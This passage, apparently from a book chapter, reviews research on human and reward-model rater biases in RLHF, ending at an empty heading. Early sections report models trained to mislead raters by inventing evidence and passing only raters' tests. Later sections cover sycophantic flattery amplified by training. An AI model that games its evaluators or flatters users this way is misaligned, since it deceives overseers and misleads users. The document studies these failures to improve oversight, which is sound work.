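When the work is a long document, a program or hours of activity by an AI agent, the rater, like a supervisor, sees only a sample of it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on what can result from this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models of that period, with about seven billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and had people judge the models' work before and after.

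In the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words, so reading a whole passage in that time required a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

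After training, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although it was hardly more often correct. Their own judgements became worse:

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
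| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The raters were still making an effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

The programming result shows how a model can learn to fit the part of its work that raters check. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all the tests that raters wrote in the main study, even though the model was not trained on those tests. Its code was also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their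 tests.

The experiment's wider conclusion, that standard training teaches models to mislead people, has since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

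Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, full passages and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also found a milder fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off.

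These flaws weaken the claim about training much more than the evidence about raters. Before any reinforcement learning, the readers already accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, and the programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes reading habits that would produce such errors. Evaluators skimmed, matched keywords and filled gaps in fluent answers themselves. When a model lacked the information and offered something related instead, they rarely marked it down. (A confident tone makes this worse, as the next section explains.)

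### Help from an AI assistant

Developers have tried to make up for raters' limits by giving them an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. People without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

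The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This implies people who saw that evidence judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

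Showing raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. The evidence helped inexperienced raters, but as they improved with practice, it stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 3,957 items and 416 raters. The tasks included fact-checking, spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. One form of assistance listed up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. The other divided the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. The verdict of three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task.

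Those averages include a large loss on questions that the AI model got wrong. On these, unassisted raters gave the right answer 36.7% of the time, and raters who saw the candidate answers only 20.6%. With the divided task, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy was higher with assistance mainly where the AI was already right. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time, against 81.2% and 84.9% with help. The study doesn't establish that assistance caused the difference, and a plan is far shorter than a log of several hours' work. The result is still a poor sign for anyone who relies on assisted raters to catch dangerous agents.

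The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both of Shi and colleagues' methods show raters the AI's own answers, which Jain and colleagues had found to cause over-reliance. In one dataset, 96% of the parts were already filled in, so the raters mostly reviewed the AI's work. The assistants also had no search engine, and accuracy on one fact-checking dataset fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Developers who want people to correct an AI should give them evidence and measure their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong.

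Expertise only partly helps raters catch errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. When they noticed an error, they often left their own scores unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

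### More time, samples and notes

More time should help when raters can find the answer by looking for it. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But more time won't give raters knowledge they lack, and a programmer who writes only simple tests may use an extra ten minutes to write more simple tests. In programming, automatic tests can catch some of the errors that raters miss.

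The comparison with the workplace suggests that raters should judge a random sample of an agent's steps. An agent's summary of its own work resembles the conversation in which a supervisor learns what an employee knows, and it may leave out what went wrong. Random sampling works well for judging typical quality but often misses rare failures. If a rater reads 50 of the 500 steps in a log and one step was harmful, the chance of seeing it is 10%. With five harmful steps, the chance of seeing at least one is about 41%. A developer who worries about single catastrophic actions needs a way to direct raters to suspicious steps. An AI can pick these out, but it will miss some too.

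The case for taking notes during a long reading rests on thin workplace evidence. Notes should help a rater who has forgotten page 3 by page 40. They would be most useful if they recorded where each problem occurs, so that a second person could check the passage itself instead of the first rater's impression of it.

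## Halo, confident tone and agreement with the rater's own views

Raters who have read every line of a response can still misjudge it because of halo, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets on a US Army scale, the scores for intelligence correlated at .64 with those for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. When eight judges rated cadets, general ability as an officer correlated at .67 on average with flying ability, a highly specialised skill. Intelligent cadets are not necessarily strong, so part of these correlations probably came from the judges. The textbook's explanation is that a judge who likes someone tends to rate that person high on every favourable quality, and a judge who dislikes someone tends to rate that person low on all of them.

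*Tests of three causal models of halo rater error* (Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro, 1994) compared three explanations of halo: the rater forms a general impression and the separate ratings follow from it, one striking quality influences the other ratings, or the rater doesn't grasp how the criteria differ. The general impression explanation held up best. Someone rating a chatbot's answer might likewise decide after the opening paragraph that it is good, then give it a 5 for accuracy, clarity and tone. This rater already knows what accuracy means, so clearer definitions of the criteria won't help much.

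### True and illusory halo

People who understand a subject tend to explain it both more accurately and more clearly, so an honest rater will often score them high on both. Psychologists call a real correlation between qualities true halo, and the extra correlation that raters add illusory halo. If accuracy and clarity correlate at .50 across a set of responses but the ratings correlate at .70, the raters have exaggerated the link. Researchers who have only the ratings can't tell how much of the .70 is real.

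Murphy, Jako and Anhalt built a wider criticism on this problem in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993). They argue that every major element of the usual view of halo, as a common and harmful rater error, is wrong or problematic, and they ask applied researchers to stop using halo measures as outcomes. Measures of leniency have a similar weakness, since an average score of 4.5 may come from a generous supervisor or a good team. A researcher who calls either figure an error has to assume how good the work really was.

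Laboratory studies can avoid this assumption because the researchers know what the raters saw. One of them, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, concluded that measures of rater error do not always indicate inaccurate ratings, and that researchers must also consider how much true halo the performances contain. If a rater's general impression is right, it can make the score more accurate on a criterion that the rater hardly observed.

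Correlations among ratings may not even follow the real correlations among the qualities being rated, known as true halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) noted little evidence that differences in true halo affect the correlations among ratings.

Halo also does not seem to be a fixed habit of particular raters. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured its stability on a scale where 1 would mean that the same raters always showed the most halo. Stability was only .20 when raters watched the same people behave differently, .18 when the people changed too, and moderate when raters saw the same people in the same scenes. A developer who dismisses raters because their scores on different criteria are highly correlated may therefore lose people who happened to receive a batch of uniformly good or uniformly bad responses.

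### Correlated scores in preference data

Preference data with several criteria raises the same difficulty. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA in which people scored more than 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness correlated at .94 with correctness, .50 with coherence, .18 with complexity and .06 with verbosity. In an earlier version of the dataset, helpfulness and correctness correlated at .85.

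The same people scored both helpfulness and correctness, so the .94 correlation between the two could reflect strong halo. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that correctness had more influence on helpfulness because almost all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4. That is plausible, since a wrong answer is rarely much help. The collection method probably raised the correlation too. The earlier dataset had one rater per response, while the new one kept the three raters who agreed most with one another. Averaging their scores removes random slips, which raises correlations.

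The low figure for verbosity doesn't rule out halo either, because liking an answer gives raters a reason to call it correct but not to call it long or short. To find out how much the general impression affects ratings, researchers need to change one quality of a response and keep the others the same.

### Answers to the wrong question

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowd workers to look for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements, in pairs of responses from language models. In some pairs, one response was the model's answer to a different prompt. Such a response should be marked irrelevant, but it is no more likely to contain false statements, and workers were instructed to judge facts in absolute terms.

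The crowd workers still marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the others. They did not mark them down for repetition, refusal to answer or formatting, which are easy to see. Halo seems to do most harm where checking takes effort. Some workers may also have marked factual errors because they ignored the instructions and counted a true description of the wrong product as a false statement.

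Halo also affects how people rate images. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), people rank AI-generated images higher when the faces in them are more attractive. Reward models learn the same bias, and image models trained on these preferences produce faces that are more attractive and less varied.

### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, and had crowd workers judge 1,500 responses. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the responses were. The researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each type of error.

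Compared with the researchers, the crowd workers undercounted factual errors by about 5 percentage points in the cautious answers, 16 in the ordinary ones and 22 in the assertive ones. The crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones, but they contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their error counts are not perfectly neutral. The models also date from 2023, but the result is mainly about readers, who have changed less than the models have.

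Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at .68. Different people gave the two ratings, so an individual rater's halo can't explain the correlation. People may like a confident tone, or better answers may tend to sound more confident. Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on a single overall score would therefore get only a weak signal about factual accuracy, even from errors that raters notice.

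### Length and formatting

People also seem to respond to features they never mention when asked what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset, who had said how much they valued seven qualities before they scored 29,347 responses. They valued helpfulness and factual accuracy most, at about 90 and 89 out of 100. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and the language of refusals were linked to the scores at least as strongly as text measures meant to capture the seven qualities.

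This doesn't show that people care more about length than truth. A program can count words exactly but can only approximate accuracy from an answer's wording, which gave length an advantage in the comparison. Longer answers may also contain more of what the person asked for. People who valued a particular quality also gave higher scores to models that other participants had found strong on it, so their ratings reflected more than surface features.

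Raters' written reasons can't settle the question. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, 31.2% of the reasons contained words about length or detail. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the instructions told raters to focus on substance, only 5.9% of reasons concerned style, and 1.4% concerned similarity to the prompt. The researchers take these low shares as a sign that the guidance worked. They may also mean that raters learned which reasons to give, and Wu's experiment with swapped preferences is also grounds for caution.

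Reward models provide more direct evidence, because a developer can change one feature of a response and see how the reward changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and AI judges chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and links these biases to the training data.

Not all of the newest reward models favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either short or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had tried to remove the length bias, did worse with the padded version and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. The bias against caution was more consistent, with all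 five models scoring wrong answers higher when they sounded certain than when they began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Researchers can now also search for biases that nobody has thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses one language model to examine responses and their rewards and suggest features that might matter. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature, and the program keeps the features that raise the reward even though an AI judge prefers responses without them. The search found that a leading open reward model gives higher rewards to answers about politics when they have triple spaces between words. The model also gives higher rewards to bold text, and to lists in how-to guides. When users asked about events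 that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by about 2.5 points, although the AI judge usually preferred the version without them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies that people would choose the version with invented details about 93% of the time.

Raters are very unlikely to have wanted triple spaces, so some biases in reward models evidently arise in training rather than in people. Developers should therefore test raters before blaming them for a bias. They could use the rewriting method here too, by asking raters to compare an answer with a copy that differs only in tone or formatting. The result would show how much that feature affects the raters' choices.

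### Friends, groups and shared opinions

Supervisors' feelings about the people they rate also affect their ratings. Early studies described in *Procedures in employment psychology* found that judges rated their friends higher than others, and that supervisors tended to rate long-serving employees above new ones. One suggested reason for the latter is that supervisors don't like to admit that employees have failed to improve under their direction.

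Differences between groups are harder to interpret. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) combined 53 samples of Black and white employees with both ratings and objective measures. The average gaps between the groups were fairly small and about the same size for both kinds of measure, but the gap in ratings was larger than the gap in comparable objective measures of performance. Rater bias could explain that difference, and so could parts of the job that the objective measures left out. To isolate the effect of similarity between rater and employee, researchers would need raters from both groups to judge the same employees.

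Contractors who rate chatbot responses can agree or disagree with them, although friendship isn't a factor as it can be when rating employees. Developers worry about this because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

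Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may favor answers that agree with the user. Raters may find an agreeable answer kinder, whatever they think themselves, or they may share the user's mistake and think the agreeable answer is correct. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, as in PRISM, and weaker in projects like OpenAI's Project Lily, where contractors rate answers to other people's prompts. This prediction is a conjecture, and using separate raters would not help with misconceptions that most people hold.

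In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite an explanation in which OpenAI attributes this kind of decline to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. A user may enjoy a flattering answer and find out only later that the advice was poor. The case fits the research on raters, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from people's ratings, because a company changes many things in one update.

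### How training enlarges a small tilt

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the finished model. Suppose that raters choose the more assertive of two equally good answers 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will fit this with a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. How far training then moves the language model depends on the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, written λ. A smaller λ lets the model change more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out what happens if training reaches its ideal end point:

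new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / λ)

With a λ of 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds of an assertive answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that began by giving equal numbers of assertive and cautious answers would end up giving about seven assertive answers for every cautious one. The table shows the share of assertive answers after training, starting from 50%.

| Raters choose the assertive answer | Reward gap | Share after training, λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
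|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when λ is 1 and exaggerates it when λ is lower. Hiring more raters does not change the gap, as with any bias that raters share.

Real training stops short of the ideal, and the result depends on the starting point. If only 1% of the original model's answers were assertive, the same gap of 0.20 would raise the share to about 7%. If the reward model scores an answer a full point lower for being inaccurate, that gap is too small to make up the difference. The danger is greatest when an answer's assertive tone keeps raters from noticing that it is inaccurate, because their ratings then don't train the reward model to deduct the point.

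Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, the one they kept repeated the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and corrected it more often on the rest.

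Optimisation can therefore strengthen either honesty or flattery, depending on which the reward model scores higher. The strength of raters' preferences also matters. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in three comparisons and the correction 90% of the time in a fourth, the average reward will be higher for the correction.

### Judging one criterion at a time

An old remedy for halo is to rate everybody on one ability before going on to the next, and *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that this reduces the effect. A rater of chatbot answers could check twenty answers for accuracy, then reread them to judge clarity. This takes more reading, and the evidence for it comes from ratings of people. The nearest evidence from preference data is in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, which reports less bias towards attractive faces when people ranked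 images by fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. A narrower question seems to leave less room for a general impression.

Developers can also have a different person score each criterion, so that one rater's general impression can't carry over from accuracy to clarity. Comparing these scores with those from raters who score both criteria helps developers estimate halo. If accuracy and clarity correlate at .70 when one person scores both, but much less when two people score one each, part of the difference is probably halo. The rest comes from ordinary disagreement between raters, which lowers any correlation across people, so developers have to allow for it.

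However, using separate raters does not make the individual scores accurate. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the people who missed errors in assertive answers were not scoring overall quality or tone, but they saw the whole answer, and its tone influenced them. To remove that influence, a developer would have to change what the raters see, for instance by having them check individual claims taken from the answer.

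### Correcting for length and agreement

Length is easier to correct for after the ratings are in, because a computer can measure it exactly. *HelpSteer2* trains the reward model to predict verbosity as a separate score, so that it can learn to tell wordiness from quality. Fein and colleagues instead correct finished reward models. They compare a model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, find the direction that separates them, and remove it before the model computes the reward. On new prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from .10 to .04, while accuracy on a standard test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for answers that admit doubt.

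The correction for length can go too far, and some reward models give long correct answers lower scores. The right length also varies from person to person. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their scores than people who had asked for shorter ones. A developer who removes all effect of length from the reward also removes the real preference for detail among people who want longer answers.

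Sycophancy is hard to correct in this way. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Attempts to remove agreement in the same way as length also made the models less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right, or had other drawbacks. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement only when the user's belief is false. That requires a program that can recognise both the false belief and a response that endorses it, and a language model trained against such a program may learn to agree in ways the program does not detect.

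## Leniency, severity and the choice between scoring and comparing

Raters who judge accuracy, clarity and tone separately may still score all three too high. Supervisors rarely give the lowest grades on an appraisal form, and most of their scores fall at or just above the middle of the scale. The scores still carry information. Cappelli and Conyon (2016), in *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?*, studied one US firm from 2001 to 2007 and found that scores varied considerably between employees, and for the same employee over time.

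Scores for AI responses also cluster together. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had crowd workers score 1,000 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model from that year, on a scale of 1 to 7. About 80% of the scores were above the midpoint, and many were 7s. The researchers concluded that the responses were good. But when people compared Alpaca with an OpenAI model on a different set of prompts, Alpaca won only 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The results are compatible, since both models may have written good answers. Still, we can't tell from high scores alone whether the answers were good or the raters were generous.

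### One rater's habit and everybody's inflation

Suppose a firm's employees deserve an average score of 3.0 but their supervisors give them an average of 3.8. Two of the supervisors have teams that both deserve 3.0, but one gives an average of 4.3 and the other 3.3. The second looks severe next to the others but is still 0.3 too generous. Comparing supervisors shows how their scoring differs, but not how far their scores are from what the employees deserve.

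McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, traces efforts to deal with raters' individual habits back to 1922, when Kingsbury warned employers about "high markers" and "low markers" and advised them to check each rater against the organisation's average. Ford proposed correction factors in 1931. Guilford argued in 1954 that the tendency to rate high or low was a stable characteristic of the person, not merely a result of the form or the setting.

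It is hard to predict which raters will be severe. In McNeal's data from a multinational healthcare organisation, strong performers did not rate others more harshly, though McNeal had expected them to. People who rated their own work highly were slightly more generous to others.

Developers can measure severity more easily than employers can, because they decide who rates what. If a developer assigns responses at random, every rater gets a batch of about the same quality. When a rater's scores typically vary by one point around their average, the average of 200 scores has a margin of error of about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a habit of scoring half a point low.

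Inflation that all raters share doesn't change the order of responses until the scale runs out. If everybody adds a point on a scale that ends at 7, responses that deserve 6 and 7 both get a 7, and no later correction can separate them. Shared inflation also misleads a developer who compares an average with a fixed target, such as a rule to release a model once it scores 6. (Workplace leniency has motives, such as concern for the employee, that hardly apply to a chatbot's answer.)

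### What a comparison cancels

The simplest remedy for individual severity is to have the same rater judge both items. Write a rater's score as

score = quality − severity + noise

The same rater's scores for responses A and B then differ by

score(A) − score(B) = quality(A) − quality(B) + noise(A) − noise(B)

When one rater compares two responses, the rater's severity doesn't affect which one wins. Suppose that response A deserves a 5 and response B a 4. A strict rater who takes off 1.5 points gives them 3.5 and 2.5, apart from noise, and still prefers A. But if the strict rater scores only A, and a rater who takes nothing off scores B, then B wins by 4 to 3.5.

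The noise doesn't cancel. The difference between two scores contains two independent errors, so it has twice the error variance of a single score.

Developers can get this benefit from scores too. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, each rater scored both responses to a prompt, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) treats the difference between the two scores as the rater's preference. A difference of one point counts as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. On 24% of the pairs, raters preferred different responses and at least one had a significant preference, a conflict that severity can't explain.

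### Rankings and forced distributions at work

Workplace evidence favours comparing workers over scoring them. The National Research Council cites a 1988 review of clerical jobs by Nathan and Alexander, in which ability tests correlated .34 with supervisors' scores, .51 with their rankings and .54 with job samples. An ability test is only a rough guide to how well someone works, but Heneman's 1986 review found that comparative ratings also tracked measured results more closely than scores did.

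Goffin and Olson argue in *Is It All Relative?* (2011) that comparative judgements are also more valid for attitudes and personality traits. Yet *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance* (2016) cites an estimate that less than 4% of published research on performance ratings has involved comparative methods.

Some employers rule out grade inflation by comparing employees under a forced distribution, which fixes the share of people who get each grade, for example 20% at the top, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. This can raise a firm's average performance, partly because people with low ratings leave. It can do so even if many grades are unfair, as long as the ranking is better than chance.

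Unfair grades are likely in small teams. Suppose 10% of a firm's employees perform poorly and the firm assigns people to teams of ten at random. Only 39% of the teams will have exactly one poor performer. Another 35% will have none, so their supervisors must give the lowest grade to someone who doesn't deserve it. The remaining 26% will have two or more, and at least one of them will avoid the lowest grade. The share of poor performers is more stable in a large department, but there somebody has to rank employees when no single supervisor knows them all.

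### What a choice between two responses leaves out

A pairwise comparison works like a forced distribution for a group of two, since one response wins even if both are bad. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes an option for pairs in which neither response is valid, but raters could use it only for egregious failures, when both responses deserved a 1 or 2 for helpfulness. If both followed the prompt without a critical error but needed improvement, raters had to choose between them. A reward model trained on such choices learns to rank responses, but its scores don't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

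A choice also doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that relies only on choices between responses can systematically find the model people would most prefer. Suppose models X and Y answer 100 prompts. X has a slightly nicer style on 60 of them, and Y avoids a serious factual error on the other 40. X wins by 60 to 40. But if people would pay 10 cents each time for the nicer style and $2 each time to avoid the error, X's advantages are worth $6 in total and Y's are worth $80.

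A reward model can recover some of this information from how strongly raters agree, because large differences tend to produce lopsided votes. But a small difference that everybody notices produces a lopsided vote too. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for better responses. Training on both these judgements and choices gave better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on choices alone.

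When two responses are about equally good, a forced choice still makes raters pick a winner. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties, and 30.9% of the verdicts were ties. Without that option, raters would have had to decide those pairs by chance or by some trivial feature. But the standard Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, and Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training.

Choices can also contradict each other. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024), a study of AI rankers, describes judgements that rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Such preferences are called intransitive, and the psychologist Amos Tversky described them in people in 1969. No set of rewards can reproduce them, since r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

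Pooling can produce this circle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three responses A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B (Ana and Cleo), B to C (Ana and Ben), and C to A (Ben and Cleo). Average scores can't form such a circle, because numbers always fall into an order.

### When scores and choices conflict

Scores and choices often disagree, which suggests that they measure different things. Bansal and colleagues compared the two on 500 pairs made from their 1,000 scored responses. They turned the scores into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied, and compared these with the choices people made when they saw both responses. The results matched on only 40.6% of pairs. Chance alone would have produced a match on about 33%, given how often each method produced a tie or a winner.

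On 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and on 14.2% they gave opposite winners.

Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, because one group of 13 workers gave the scores and a different group of 13 made the choices. Even among the workers making choices, one person's verdict matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a half match when just one side called a tie.

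The raters' explanations suggest that the method mattered too. In one case, raters comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but raters who scored the responses separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Seeing two responses together may draw raters' attention to how they differ and away from what the user asked for.

The method can even change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained some reward models on scores and others on choices, all supplied by GPT-3.5, and used them to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against the OpenAI model's answers:

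| How people judged the answers | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on scores | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A developer who trains and tests with choices alone may therefore overestimate the improvement.

A fairer comparison has the same people use both methods on the same items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 150 Chinese paintings and 15 experts, five for each type of painting. The experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on five criteria and compared pairs of them on the same criteria. Their agreement, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was .795 for comparisons and .697 for scores. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

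Severity can't explain this gap, because the measure uses only the order in which each expert ranks the paintings. A more likely reason is that five grades are too few to put 50 paintings in order. Comparisons were also better than grades at separating paintings that the experts had jointly sorted into high, medium and low quality (92% against 86%).

Zhao and colleagues then combined the methods. They used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points, and ordered the rest using the comparisons. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly the same results, differing by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the fixed points, the average difference was 0.28. A developer could likewise have raters score a small set of chatbot responses and compare many more, but would need to check that raters agree on enough of the scores to supply the fixed points.

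### Estimating each rater's severity

Developers who need scores can also estimate how severe each rater is and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 and which researchers use widely for essays and other work that people have to grade. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries, with separate versions for human raters and AI judges:

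ln(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log-odds of a score of c + 1 rather than c, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, and ρ is the severity of the rater. The difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy, is δ, which is high if good scores on that criterion are hard to get. The threshold τ is how hard it is to move from c to c + 1.

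Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the rater's severity is 0.5, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.3. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the rater gives either a 3 or a 4, the probability of a 4 is therefore about 62%. For a rater whose severity is 1.5, the probability falls to about 38%.

Correcting for severity can reverse a ranking. Two hypothetical raters, Lee and Kim, have rated many of the same responses from 1 to 5, and Lee's scores are about 1.5 points higher on average. With a single criterion that has a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the model's severity estimates are about −1.5 for Lee and +1.5 for Kim. Lee alone then rates response A, and Kim alone rates response B.

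| Response | Rater | Score | Quality minus severity | Rater's severity | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lee | 4 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Kim | 3 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

With these thresholds, a response usually gets a 3 when its quality equals the rater's severity, and a 4 when its quality is about 2 points above it. The fourth column follows from these values, and adding the rater's severity to it gives the estimated quality. B has the higher estimated quality, although its score was lower. If Lee had rated B, its expected score under the model would be about 4.4.

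The correction depends on the responses that Lee and Kim both rated. If no shared responses linked them, directly or through other raters, and the developer had not assigned responses at random, Lee's higher scores could mean either that Lee is generous or that Lee got better responses. The model also measures severity relative to the other raters, so it can't correct the scores if everyone is a point too generous.

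Under the Rasch model, a good rater is consistent enough for one number to describe their severity well. Raters do not have to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), an early use of the model on human labels, points out that raters of very different severity should give different answers about the same comment. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit to the model as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, rather than a reason to adjust the model. For example, a rater who scores good answers low and poor ones high may have misread the scale.

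Real raters are less consistent than the basic model assumes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that such models typically treat a rater's severity as the same for every piece of work and at every point in the sequence. Contrast effects violate the assumption that severity stays the same throughout the sequence. Jackson and colleagues' study of British managers is evidence against the assumption that it is the same for every piece of work, since supervisors' reactions to particular managers mattered more than the supervisors' general severity.

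### Correcting ratings of news summaries

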